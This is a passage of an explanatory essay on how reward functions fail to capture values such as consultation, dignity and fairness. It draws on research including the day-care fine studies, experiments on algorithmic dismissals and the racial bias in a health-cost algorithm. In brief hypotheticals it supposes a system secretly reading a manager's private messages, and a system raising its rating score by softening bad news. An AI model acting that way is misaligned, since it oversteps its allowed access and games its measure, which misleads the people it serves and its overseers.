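- Continuity: preferences vary smoothly as the probabilities of outcomes change.
- Independence: adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two options does not change which one the person prefers.

So if people's choices are consistent in this sense, a single scale can represent them, however different the values behind them feel.

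People who violate the conditions also seem open to exploitation. Suppose Ana has job A and cannot compare it with job B. Job A-minus is job A with $100 less pay, so she prefers A to A-minus, but she can't compare A-minus with B either. Someone offers her B in exchange for A, then A-minus in exchange for B. She accepts both offers because she has no preference against either trade, and she ends up with her original job at $100 less pay. Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses one to argue that rationality requires completeness.

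Elliott Thornley, whose argument Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt, replies that Ana can protect herself without ranking the jobs. She only has to refuse any offer that is worse than something she has already given up. She gave up A, and A-minus is worse than A, so she keeps B. Sami Petersen later turned this into a formal rule and showed that an agent who follows it is safe from money pumps. A defender of completeness could answer that Ana now behaves as if she ranked B above A-minus, and that after enough offers her refusals might produce a full ranking. But that ranking would depend on the order in which the offers arrived, so it would be a poor guide to what she values.

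Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that representing behaviour with a utility function proves little, since even an agent that does nothing can be described as maximizing some utility. Many utility functions are also too hard to compute with, so a real agent could only approximate them. These points suggest that completeness is optional for a rational agent. They don't settle how an agent should choose between options it cannot rank, which a care-home scheduler may have to do to post a roster by Friday.

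Researchers have several ways to handle gaps. One is to give each option a range of values instead of a single number. If roster A is worth between 3 and 7 and roster B between 4 and 6, the ranges overlap and the system treats the two as incomparable. If B is worth between 8 and 9, the system chooses B. Another is to set limits that some values must stay within while the system maximizes the others. When a system finds a gap, it can also hand the decision back to a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would do this and help the person choose for herself. They also accept that many decisions contain no gap worth worrying about. People planning a trip, for example, are usually willing to trade time against comfort, so a single scale does no harm.

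### When a price changes the value

People often act on an understanding of what they owe one another, and putting a price on their conduct can change that understanding. A designer who adds a reward term for a value may therefore end up with something different from what she wanted to protect. The other arguments assume that the value is fixed and the reward fails to capture it.

The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini's field study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers first counted late pickups for four weeks. Six of the centres then began to fine parents about $3 each time they came more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change. Lateness rose significantly at the six centres with the fine, and it did not fall when they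 dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment over 18 weeks, again with six centres that introduced a fine and four that did not, and this time recorded each family's lateness. Lateness stayed level at the four centres without a fine. At the other six, it rose after a fine of 10 shekels began (p < 0.00001) and rose further in the three weeks after the fine ended (p = 0.0045). That second increase was not statistically significant in the original study. Families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. Gneezy and Rustichini caution that the standard tests they used do not quite suit the data.

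"A Fine Is a Price" offers two explanations. One is that the fine turned an obligation to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. The other is about incomplete contracts. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they kept coming late, and the teachers might have done something drastic. The fine showed parents that the penalty was $3.

These explanations have different consequences for reward design. If parents stopped feeling an obligation, the price changed their values, but if they only learned that lateness was cheap, their values may have stayed the same. Both explanations fit the lasting rise in lateness, since an obligation may be slow to recover and parents would not forget what they had learned. The results for individual families also fit both, because parents who often run late have the most use for a cheap service and the most to gain from learning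 that the penalty is small.

A fine in France had the opposite effect. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied the 32 municipal after-school centres of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which introduced fines in January 2013.

| | Haifa, first study | Asnières-sur-Seine |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | About $3, however late the parent | €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, rising with family income |
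| Further penalty | None | The town could exclude the child |
| Preparation | No consultation | A year of meetings with parents, staff and officials |
| Reason given to parents | None | Mainly the burden on staff and their families |
| Late pickups | Rose and stayed high | Fell from about 159 to 96 a month |

The French figures are less reliable than the Israeli ones. The town had no comparison group. Only 11 of its 32 centres had usable records for 2012, so Deschamps and Pénin scaled those up to cover all 32. At the 11 centres, late pickups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, a drop of 42%. They fell at seven centres, stayed the same at one and rose at three. Staff may have recorded lateness less carefully before the fines began, in which case the true drop was larger.

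Deschamps and Pénin credit the design of the penalty, the consultation and the message about respect for staff, but say they cannot separate the effects. The penalty alone could account for much of the drop. An hour's delay cost the richest families €40. A couple on the minimum wage with two children paid €12, more than either parent earned in an hour. Unlike the Haifa fine, the threat of exclusion kept parents unsure of the worst that could happen, though the town never excluded a child. Studies of blood donation, which Deschamps and Pénin also review, found a similar pattern with payments. Students offered less blood for a moderate payment than for none, but their offers rose again when the payment was larger. Lateness was also already rare in Asnières, at about 0.6% of pickups, so the norm against it may have been stronger there.

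So a penalty can weaken the conduct it is meant to support, but a larger penalty, or one that people helped to design, may not. The argument also applies only partly to AI. Parents paid the Haifa fine themselves, whereas nobody in the care home pays or receives the scheduler's points. A reward term can weaken conduct in this way only if people feel its effects, for example if the scheduler charges nurses for turning down shifts, or if nurses come to think that managers consult them only to raise the home's score.

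### Adding terms or replacing preferences

Some researchers accept these difficulties but keep the reward function and add terms to it. Economists have likewise added terms to utility functions, even for a person's sense of identity. In AI, developers can train a separate reward model for each value and combine the scores with weights that depend on the context, such as creative writing or medical advice. This approach builds on learned rewards, which developers have already used successfully to train robots and widely used language models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the approach but consider it adequate for limited tasks.

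They see two problems when a system works across many contexts. One is that a concept such as helpfulness is hard to treat as a feature, because to judge whether an action helped someone, the system has to work out what that person was trying to do and whether the action served that aim.

The other problem arises when a system adds up its rewards over different contexts. Suppose an assistant typically earns 9 points for an hour of trip planning and 4 for an hour with someone who is grieving. It then has an incentive to steer people toward trip planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the system preferences within each sequence of contexts but none between sequences. The assistant would then try to do well at whatever the user brought up, without preferring one topic to another. They say it is still unclear how to engineer this at scale.

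Their larger proposal is to stop treating preferences as the target. They suggest modelling a human decision in stages. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the judgments against one another where she can, and then acts. The model records any gap that remains. They propose designing each AI system around norms that fit its role and that the people affected would negotiate. The care home would then ask what a good roster manager owes the staff, and most people would include consulting them, even if nobody had listed it.

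Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this as a research agenda and report no experiments of their own. They also argue that developers already use role-based norms to some extent. People who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which reflects how they think an assistant should behave rather than what they personally want. Even if that is right, a reward model still turns the ratings into one number, so changing the target does not by itself solve the problems of history, motive or incomparable values.

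In a December 2025 paper, Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. They object that plain written principles lack this structure. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to be helpful does not specify whether to supply them, explain the concepts or refuse. A thick model might accept something as a value only if people care about it for its own sake, or only if it has grown out of a real social practice. It might also include a broader value that explains when narrower ones apply, as respect for a person can explain when to be frank with them and when to be tactful.

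They say they demonstrate the approach in five areas, including democratic regulation and negotiation between AI systems. For each area, they describe a possible failure, suggest how a thick model might prevent it and list open questions, but they do not test a working system. When comparing the approaches, they call thick models "still mostly theoretical". They do point to early results, such as an interview method for eliciting values that some of them had developed, though it does not use those values to choose a model's answers.

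Another of their examples suggests that the two programmes are more similar than they seem. In simulated games, AI agents learned shared norms by watching for group behaviour that individual desires could not explain, then added those norms to their utility functions. Nobody had to list the norms in advance, which would help with a value like consultation. But the agents could only learn norms that the group already followed, so in a care home where managers have never consulted anyone, they would not learn to consult people.

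## Dignity

A care assistant may be annoyed to find her new shifts posted on a notice board without warning, but if she learns there that she has lost her job, she will probably feel that her employer has not treated her as a person. Philosophers explain what is wrong with such treatment in terms of dignity, and researchers have measured how people react when an algorithm makes the decision instead of a manager.

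### Price, dignity and esteem

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes price from dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. For Kant, skill and diligence at work have a market price, so a care home can pay for an hour of an assistant's labour and buy the next hour from someone else. But the assistant herself has dignity, and nobody may use her merely as a means. Every employer uses workers as a means of getting work done, which is wrong only if the employer treats them as nothing more than that.

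Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is a status and that calling it a value is misleading. By status he means a standing, not a rank in other people's esteem. On his view, any acceptable principle of action must be able to hold for everyone who has this standing, so dignity limits how people may act rather than being a good they should try to produce more of.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes two kinds of respect. Recognition respect means giving the fact that someone is a person proper weight in deciding how to act. Appraisal respect, or esteem, is a good opinion of someone's character or work, and people can earn or lose it. A manager who thinks an assistant careless still owes her recognition respect. A message that praises an employee's "outstanding service" while ending her employment expresses esteem but may show no recognition respect.

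### Two correct dismissals

Suppose a care home is right to dismiss two assistants, Maya and Ruth, for falsifying medication records. Maya's manager shows her the records and asks for her side of the story. He considers whether her account should change the decision, and explains why it does not. Ruth gets a text message saying that her misconduct score is 0.93, the limit is 0.85, and her door card will stop working at noon.

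A system that earns one point for each correct decision gets one point for either dismissal. As with the manager's broken promise about Christmas, the reward has no input for what makes the two cases different. If the home also deducts points for managers' time, Ruth's dismissal scores higher.

Hearings can improve accuracy, because an assistant sometimes has an explanation that clears her. An accuracy reward would therefore support some hearings, but it would leave out others that dignity requires. Suppose a wrong dismissal costs the home $20,000 and a hearing costs $200. A hearing is then worth its cost only if the chance that it prevents a wrong dismissal is more than 1%. The system would schedule a hearing when that chance is 5%, since the expected saving is $1,000, but would send a text message instead when it is 0.5% and the expected saving is only $100. People who are almost certainly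 guilty would never get a hearing, although the evidence against them does not reduce their standing as persons.

To treat Ruth with dignity, someone needed to take account of what she had to say. Putting a human in charge would not have been enough. If her manager had read the score aloud and refused to take questions, that would have been no better than sending her the message. Using a score isn't always disrespectful either, since the home could have treated it as a reason to investigate and then listened to her.

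### Reducing people to numbers

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people to judge fictional automated decisions. The five scenarios covered loans, promotions, car insurance prices, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, and all ended badly for the person concerned. Across three experiments, Binns and colleagues varied the style of explanation. One style listed how strongly each piece of information had counted for or against the person.

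Participants in experiments by Binns and colleagues worried that algorithmic decisions could be arbitrary, generalize about people and deny them dignity. The style of explanation mattered mainly to participants who saw several styles. The researchers conclude that there may be no best way to explain an algorithmic decision, so the care home could not count on a better explanation to fix Ruth's message. Every decision in the experiments was automated, so the results cannot show whether a human decision would have seemed more respectful.

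*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) compares algorithms with people. It describes how Google's personnel department proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion. The engineers rejected them, even though management could show that the algorithms were equally accurate and more efficient.

In the first experiment, 199 online workers read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Participants rated the fairness of the process at 4.92 out of 7 when managers made the choice and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They assumed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (an average of 7.5 against 6.0), but that it considered qualities such as leadership and attitude less.

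Newman and colleagues surveyed 1,654 employees of a large private university about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The decisions would be made by either a human resources team or an algorithm, based on either quantities such as hours worked or qualities such as leadership skills. Employees rated the algorithm slightly less fair than the team (3.35 versus 3.52). The choice of criteria mattered more, with quantities rated 3.30 and qualities 3.58. The two effects were additive, so employees rated the use of quantities less fair even when a human team decided, and rated the algorithm less fair even when it considered qualities. Only about 16% of the staff responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views.

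In another experiment, 197 students imagined an annual review in which employees could record a video to put their results in context. The students read that either a manager or an algorithm would evaluate the video and the same performance data. On a scale that included the statement that the process "would just reduce me to a number", students scored the algorithm at 4.80 and the manager at 4.03. They also rated the algorithm's review as less fair than the manager's, at 3.87 against 4.35.

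Newman and colleagues explain these results in terms of accuracy. People think an algorithm loses information when it turns qualities into numbers, and they consider a decision based on less information unfair. If that is the whole explanation, a developer could answer the complaint by building a more accurate system and convincing people that it is more accurate. Ruth's complaint is different, because nobody disputes that the decision was right. Newman and colleagues expect the two complaints to be linked, since ignoring relevant facts about someone can feel disrespectful in itself, but their experiments do not separate them.

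### Objections to maximizing

In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2021) tested whether people object to maximization itself. They define maximization as choosing the option expected to score best on a predefined measure, which is also how a reward-trained system works.

In one study, 707 people answered questions about decisions at a health insurance company. On a five-point scale, they rated an algorithm 0.83 points more likely than a human employee to maximize. Another 706 people imagined that their own insurer was about to give one of seven decisions to an algorithm. They were more willing to switch insurers the more the decision involved their moral values. On a scale from 1 to 5, their willingness averaged 1.81 when the algorithm would choose who received advertisements and 3.38 when it would decide whether to cover a prescribed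 medicine.

In the most direct test, 1,605 participants read that either a new employee or an algorithm would make the decisions about medicines. Some also read that the insurer would train the decision maker to maximize concrete outcomes by weighing only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows how ready participants were to switch.

| | Human employee | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of maximizing | 2.10 | 2.91 |
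| Training to maximize | 2.66 | 3.08 |

Training raised the figure by 0.56 for the human and by only 0.17 for the algorithm, presumably because participants already expected an algorithm to maximize. So people object partly to the decision rule, whether a human or an algorithm applies it. But they still preferred a maximizing human to the algorithm, so they also object to the algorithm for some other reason.

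This result may be partly due to the choice of a health insurer, which participants could easily suspect of maximizing its profit. Dietvorst and Bartels expect people to tolerate maximization less when the goal is profit than when it is welfare. The experiment did not include an algorithm that maximized patients' health.

### Who decides, and with what result

In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) asked people directly whether a decision maker had treated them with dignity. After removing 265 people who failed attention checks, they had 478 North American participants, who each read two or three short medical scenarios. In the scenarios, either a healthcare professional or an AI app diagnosed the participant's condition or decided whether the participant would get a kidney or a ventilator. Some of the same researchers had earlier run a very similar experiment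 on personnel decisions, from hiring and training to dismissal, with 446 participants.

In both experiments, one five-point scale measured respectful treatment and another measured how far people felt treated as objects. The table gives the averages.

| Decision | Result | Respect: human / AI | Treated as an object: human / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Good | 3.88 / 3.29 | 2.53 / 3.42 |
| Personnel | Bad | 3.06 / 2.92* | 3.05 / 3.62 |
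| Diagnosis | Condition found | 3.69 / 3.39 | 2.50 / 3.17 |
| Diagnosis | Condition not found | 3.55 / 3.14 | 2.78 / 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator | Received | 3.55 / 3.37* | 2.62 / 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator | Not received | 3.06 / 2.80* | 3.01 / 3.52 |

*Difference not statistically significant.

In every row, people felt more like objects when AI decided. The results for respect are weaker, and the difference is not significant for bad personnel decisions, the group that includes dismissals. But in those scenarios the manager talked to no one, analysed the same data as the AI and reached the same decision. The experiment did not vary whether anyone listened, so it does not test the difference between Maya's dismissal and Ruth's.

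The personnel experiment also invited written comments. In comments on AI decisions, about 13% of the themes were that the AI had neither respected nor disrespected the person, compared with 2–3% for human decisions. Some participants wrote that an AI cannot do either. Darwall's definition of recognition respect helps to explain this. It means giving weight to the fact that someone is a person, and people may doubt that a program gives weight to anything in that sense.

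The AI in these experiments was just an "algorithm" or "app". A current language model could ask Ruth for her account, answer her questions and write her a personal explanation. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) provides some qualitative evidence about language models from interviews in which AI generates follow-up questions. Several participants thought this could make interviewees feel less respected, for instance because the interviewer keeps looking away to check the AI's output. One also complained that an AI interviewer moves on when the time for a question runs out, and called it disrespectful for AI to question humans at all. The study relies heavily on this participant's remarks about respect. It does not repeat the earlier experiments or show how people would react to a dismissal hearing with a language model.

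### Felt indignity and real indignity

All these studies measure how people feel about a decision, and someone can feel respected even when nobody has respected her. Suppose the home replaces Ruth's text message with a warm letter signed in the name of a manager who has never seen it. Ruth might feel better treated than Maya, who left her meeting angry. But nobody considered what Ruth had to say, and the home has also deceived her.

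The personnel experiment shows how much people's feelings can depend on the result. People rated AI 3.29 for respect when it delivered good news, but a human manager only 3.06 when the news was bad. Dignity in Kant's sense cannot depend on whether someone got the promotion. A reward based on such ratings would mismeasure dignity rather than omit it, and a system could raise its score by softening or avoiding bad news. Binns and colleagues see a similar danger in explanations that make a decision seem more just by exploiting people's cognitive biases.

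Still, ratings can reveal things that no record contains, such as whether the manager had already made up his mind. What counts as disrespect also depends partly on convention. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, rather than a fact to be discovered. On that view, widely shared feelings about how a dismissal should go could help determine which dismissals are disrespectful. A Kantian would answer that a community can wrong its cleaners by humiliating them even if it is comfortable doing so. Ratings are therefore more useful for identifying possible violations than for deciding whether one has occurred.

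### When a score seems more respectful

A score can also protect people from a prejudiced manager. In the personnel experiment's written comments, participants praised AI for its lack of bias more often than humans (3.7% of themes against 1.4%). They also worried about bias more often when a human decided (2.5% against 0.6%). If Ruth's manager looks down on people with her accent, a hearing in front of him may itself be an indignity, and she could reasonably prefer the score. Respecting her means treating her both as an individual and as an equal, and it may be that neither the manager nor the score does both. An algorithm can also inherit prejudice from its data, which is a problem of fairness as well as dignity.

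The experiments do not show that people generally prefer algorithms for this reason. Newman and colleagues considered whether impartiality would make algorithms seem fairer, but found that they seemed less fair. They saw no sign that the gap was smaller among women or ethnic minorities, who might have the most to fear from a biased manager. However, the scenarios did not describe a biased manager, so the experiments cannot show what people choose when they are thinking about bias.

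People seem less willing to let an algorithm decide when the moral stakes are higher. In two further studies with about 600 people in total, Dietvorst and Bartels described a person and an algorithm as equally accurate and asked which should make six kinds of decision, from handing out coupons to rescuing people from a flood. On a scale from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm), answers in the two studies averaged 4.4 and 4.5 for the decision participants thought had the lowest moral stakes, and 3.1 and 3.2 for the one they thought had the highest.

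### Dignity as a weight or a constraint

Suppose the care home accepts that Ruth should have had a hearing and changes the system's reward to subtract $500 for every dismissal without one. If a hearing takes an hour of a manager's time, worth $200, the system will schedule one every time. But in a winter when half the managers are ill, that hour may be worth $600 elsewhere, $100 more than the penalty. The system will then cancel any hearing with less than a 0.5% chance of preventing a $20,000 mistake, so people whose guilt is nearly certain will again go without one. In Kant's terms, the home has given their dignity a price, because it can be traded for staff time.

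A penalty of $1 million would prevent such trades, but it would distort decisions about small risks. Any hearing might fail, for example because an assistant misunderstands the accusation. With this penalty, the system would spend up to $500 per hearing to cut the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. With a penalty of $1 billion, it would spend up to $500,000, and the home could spend its whole budget on interpreters.

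The home could instead make the hearing a constraint. The system would then maximize its reward only over plans in which every assistant gets a hearing before dismissal, however much money skipping one would save. The hearing would still cost $600 in the bad winter, but the home would have to give up something else to pay for it. Bader's account supports this form because, if dignity is a standing and not a value, there is no amount of it to weigh against savings.

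Weights and constraints also lead to different actions when one violation would prevent several. Suppose a system could secretly read a manager's private messages and stop him from humiliating five assistants by exposing him. If the system loses points for each violation, whoever commits it, it has a reason to read the messages, whereas a constraint on its own conduct forbids reading them.

No employer spends unlimited time on hearings, but a budget can limit how long a hearing lasts without deciding whether one takes place. The home can combine a constraint that guarantees a basic hearing with a weighted term that determines how much extra time to give. The guarantee works like the minimum levels of diversity and well-being in the recommender example. The home could also let Ruth accept $1,000 to leave without a hearing. It would then be paying for her agreement rather than deciding on its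 own what her dignity is worth, although her agreement would mean less if she badly needed the money.

Someone still has to write the constraint, and a system that maximizes within it will favor the easiest way to comply. A two-minute phone call might count as a hearing. A rule that requires human involvement may achieve just as little. In an experiment with 189 people, Newman and colleagues described several ways of setting bonuses. Participants thought the process was less fair when an algorithm led it than when staff made the decision and could consult an algorithm. This was true even when staff could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10%. The care home's rule would therefore have to specify who hears the assistant and whether that person can change the decision.

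Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that designers can constrain a maximizing algorithm to respect every moral rule, because too many rules may apply to a decision, the rules often conflict, and people do not rank them predictably. This doubt is most serious for a system that handles many kinds of decision, but lawmakers have managed to write minimum rules for particular kinds. Binns and colleagues cite European law, which gives people limited rights to meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions, and an American statute that requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. These laws provide for an explanation but do not ensure that anyone listens to the person affected.

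Even well-written constraints can conflict. Suppose the case against Ruth rests on a resident who reported her in confidence and is ashamed of what happened. Ruth cannot answer the accusation without knowing what it is, but telling her would expose the resident. If the home has made both protections absolute, the system cannot dismiss Ruth, however strong the evidence, and the resident may have to keep being cared for by her. Weighting the protections instead would always produce a decision, though perhaps not one anybody could defend to both Ruth and the resident. The home could rank the constraints in advance, or have the system pass such cases to a person. That person might find an option nobody had listed, such as letting Ruth's union representative hear the details in private.

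## Fairness

A care home could give every care worker a hearing before dismissal and still make the same three people work every Christmas Day. Those three would have a complaint about distributive fairness. If the manager let her friends choose their shifts before anyone else saw the list, the other staff would have a complaint about procedural fairness, even if the shifts were divided evenly.

A reward based on a total or an average does not reflect either complaint. Suppose the home surveys its ten assistants and rewards the scheduler for their average satisfaction with their shifts, on a scale from 0 to 10. One roster leaves everyone at 5, and another leaves five assistants at 8 and five at 2. Both average 5. If one of the happier assistants were at 9 instead of 8, the unequal roster would average 5.1 and the scheduler would pick it. The average is also the same whether the manager drew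 lots for the good shifts or gave them to her friends, as long as the survey covers only the shifts themselves.

Maximizing total satisfaction sometimes leads to an equal split. Suppose unpopular shifts get harder to bear as they pile up, so that an assistant who works k of them loses k² points of satisfaction. Two assistants who share ten such shifts equally lose 50 points between them, whereas one who works all ten loses 100, so a scheduler that maximizes total satisfaction would split them equally. But if Leila minds her shifts half as much as Tom minds his, total satisfaction over nine shifts is highest when Leila works six and Tom works three. Some people would find that sensible, and others would say it is unfair to give Leila more unpopular shifts because she minds them less.

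### A utility function with envy and guilt

Economists have tried to write a concern for fair shares into the objective itself. The best-known version comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and they write the utility of person i as:

U_i = x_i − α_i/(n − 1) · Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i/(n − 1) · Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

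Here x_i is the money person i receives, n is the number of people, and each sum runs over everyone else. The weight α, often called envy, applies to being behind others, and β, often called guilt, applies to being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is never stronger than envy and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. With β at 0.5, someone who is ahead doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the person behind. At 1, she would be willing to throw a dollar away just to shrink her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible.

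They apply the function to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10 units and the responder's envy weight is 1. An offer of 2 leaves 8 for the proposer, so accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 − (8 − 2) = −4. She refuses, since that gives her 0. For any offer s below 5, her utility from accepting is s − (10 − 2s) = 3s − 10, so she accepts only if s is at least 3.33. In general, a responder with envy weight α accepts only if her share is at least α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter of the money for a weight of 0.5 and four-ninths for a weight of 4.

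A proposer that models people as caring only about money would expect the responder to accept any positive amount. It would offer 0.01, she would refuse, and it would get nothing. Human proposers rarely make this mistake. Across 875 observations in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum was worth three months of the participants' income, and 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%.

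Responders differ, however, and some accept any offer. To match the experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people have an envy weight of 0, 30% a weight of 0.5, 30% a weight of 1 and 10% a weight of 4. The table shows what a proposer would earn on average against this population.

| Offer out of 10 | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 3.0 |
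| 2.5 | 60% | 4.5 |
| 3.33 | 90% | 6.0 |
| 4.44 | 100% | 5.6 |

The money-only proposer does badly, but it doesn't always get nothing. If it could learn from refusals, it would raise its offer to 3.33 without caring about fairness. Pursuing its reward would then protect the responder's share up to a point, much as the care-home scheduler might provide two hours of consultation because they prevent absences.

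That protection depends on the responder's power to refuse. Fehr and Schmidt describe a French experiment in which several responders competed for one proposer's offer, and the proposer traded with one of those who accepted. By the fifth round, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15% of the money. Even people who hate inequality may behave this way, because refusing doesn't make the result more equal if someone else is going to accept. Likewise, learning from staff responses would do little to make a scheduler treat assistants fairly if the assistants were easy to replace, and their acceptance of bad shifts would not show that they thought the shifts fair.

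The function has other limits as a model for reward design. It counts only inequality between oneself and others, so if two colleagues are both better off than an assistant, her utility does not change when the manager takes from one and gives to the other, provided both stay ahead of her. It also takes equal shares as the benchmark, which is reasonable in a laboratory where strangers receive their roles at random. Care-home staff, however, might think a fair share of shifts depends on seniority, contracts or family duties. And the function contains only final payoffs, so an 8–2 split has the same utility whether a greedy proposer chose it or it was decided by a coin toss. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but left them out because modelling them requires a theory that is much harder to apply. They argue that the function can still capture some of the effect of intentions indirectly.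 In a later survey, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) compare the wish to reduce inequality with other motives, including revenge and concern for whoever has least.

### Judging a procedure without its outcome

Researchers can study procedural fairness on its own by hiding the outcomes of decisions. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) asked 1,598 American online workers about three kinds of government decision: where police should search people for weapons, which students a school should admit and where refugees should settle. Each participant read about one method of making all three decisions and rated it from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out.

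| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person who uses an algorithm and always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Newman and colleagues attributed people's dislike of algorithms in personnel decisions to doubts about accuracy. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, expected accuracy explains only part of the differences in perceived fairness. It accounts for much of the advantage of combining an algorithm with a full human analysis. But participants rated an algorithm alone as less fair than a person alone, even though they thought the two were about equally accurate, and controlling for expected accuracy barely changed this gap. A reward for correct decisions would therefore leave out something people want from the procedure.

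The differences are small, and every procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale. Participants also rated a person working alone and one who usually follows the algorithm as not significantly different in fairness. An agency could therefore keep its fairness ratings up with an official who rarely checks the algorithm's output.

People sometimes prefer an automated system to a human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that in an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black people were underrepresented in the local police.

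### When cost stands in for need

The best-documented case of an unfair proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compares 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, using their medical records, their costs and the scores that one widely used algorithm had given them.

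The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many people this affected. Of the patients who scored above the 97th percentile, 17.7% were Black. The researchers replaced healthier White patients in this group with sicker Black patients who had scored below that cutoff, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

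The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did this well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. At the median score, Black patients averaged $5,147 and White patients averaged $4,995.

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. All the patients had insurance, but poorer ones may have struggled to get transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. Whatever the causes, a patient who gets less care costs less. Even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would give that patient a lower score than an equally sick patient who got more care, so better data or a more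 powerful model would not have removed the bias.

This system mismeasured need, and its objective left out equal treatment of equally sick people. Obermeyer and colleagues changed the prediction target rather than adding a term for fairness. They trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict something different, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each one ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of top group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
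|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. These patients accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so the hospital would have had to accept somewhat less accurate cost predictions. That would be a real loss if the programme existed only to save money, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on some other kinds of care.

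Human judgment corrected very little of the bias. The algorithm referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients predicted to be sickest within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. Adding a person to the procedure may make it seem fairer, as it did for Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants, without making the allocation much fairer.

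### What developers and regulators did next

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version. The researchers cautioned that other developers might respond differently.

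In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that bans discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the definition covers paper flowcharts as well as software. According to a summary by the Salus Group, health-care organizations must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use these tools. A court later struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity, but HHS confirmed in a Federal Register notice (2026) that the other provisions remain in force.

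Two other federal decisions in 2026 went the opposite way. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a new HHS rule under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer establish discrimination using disparate impact, which is evidence that a practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. The evidence against the health-cost algorithm was of this kind, since the choice of target harmed Black patients whether or not anyone meant it to.

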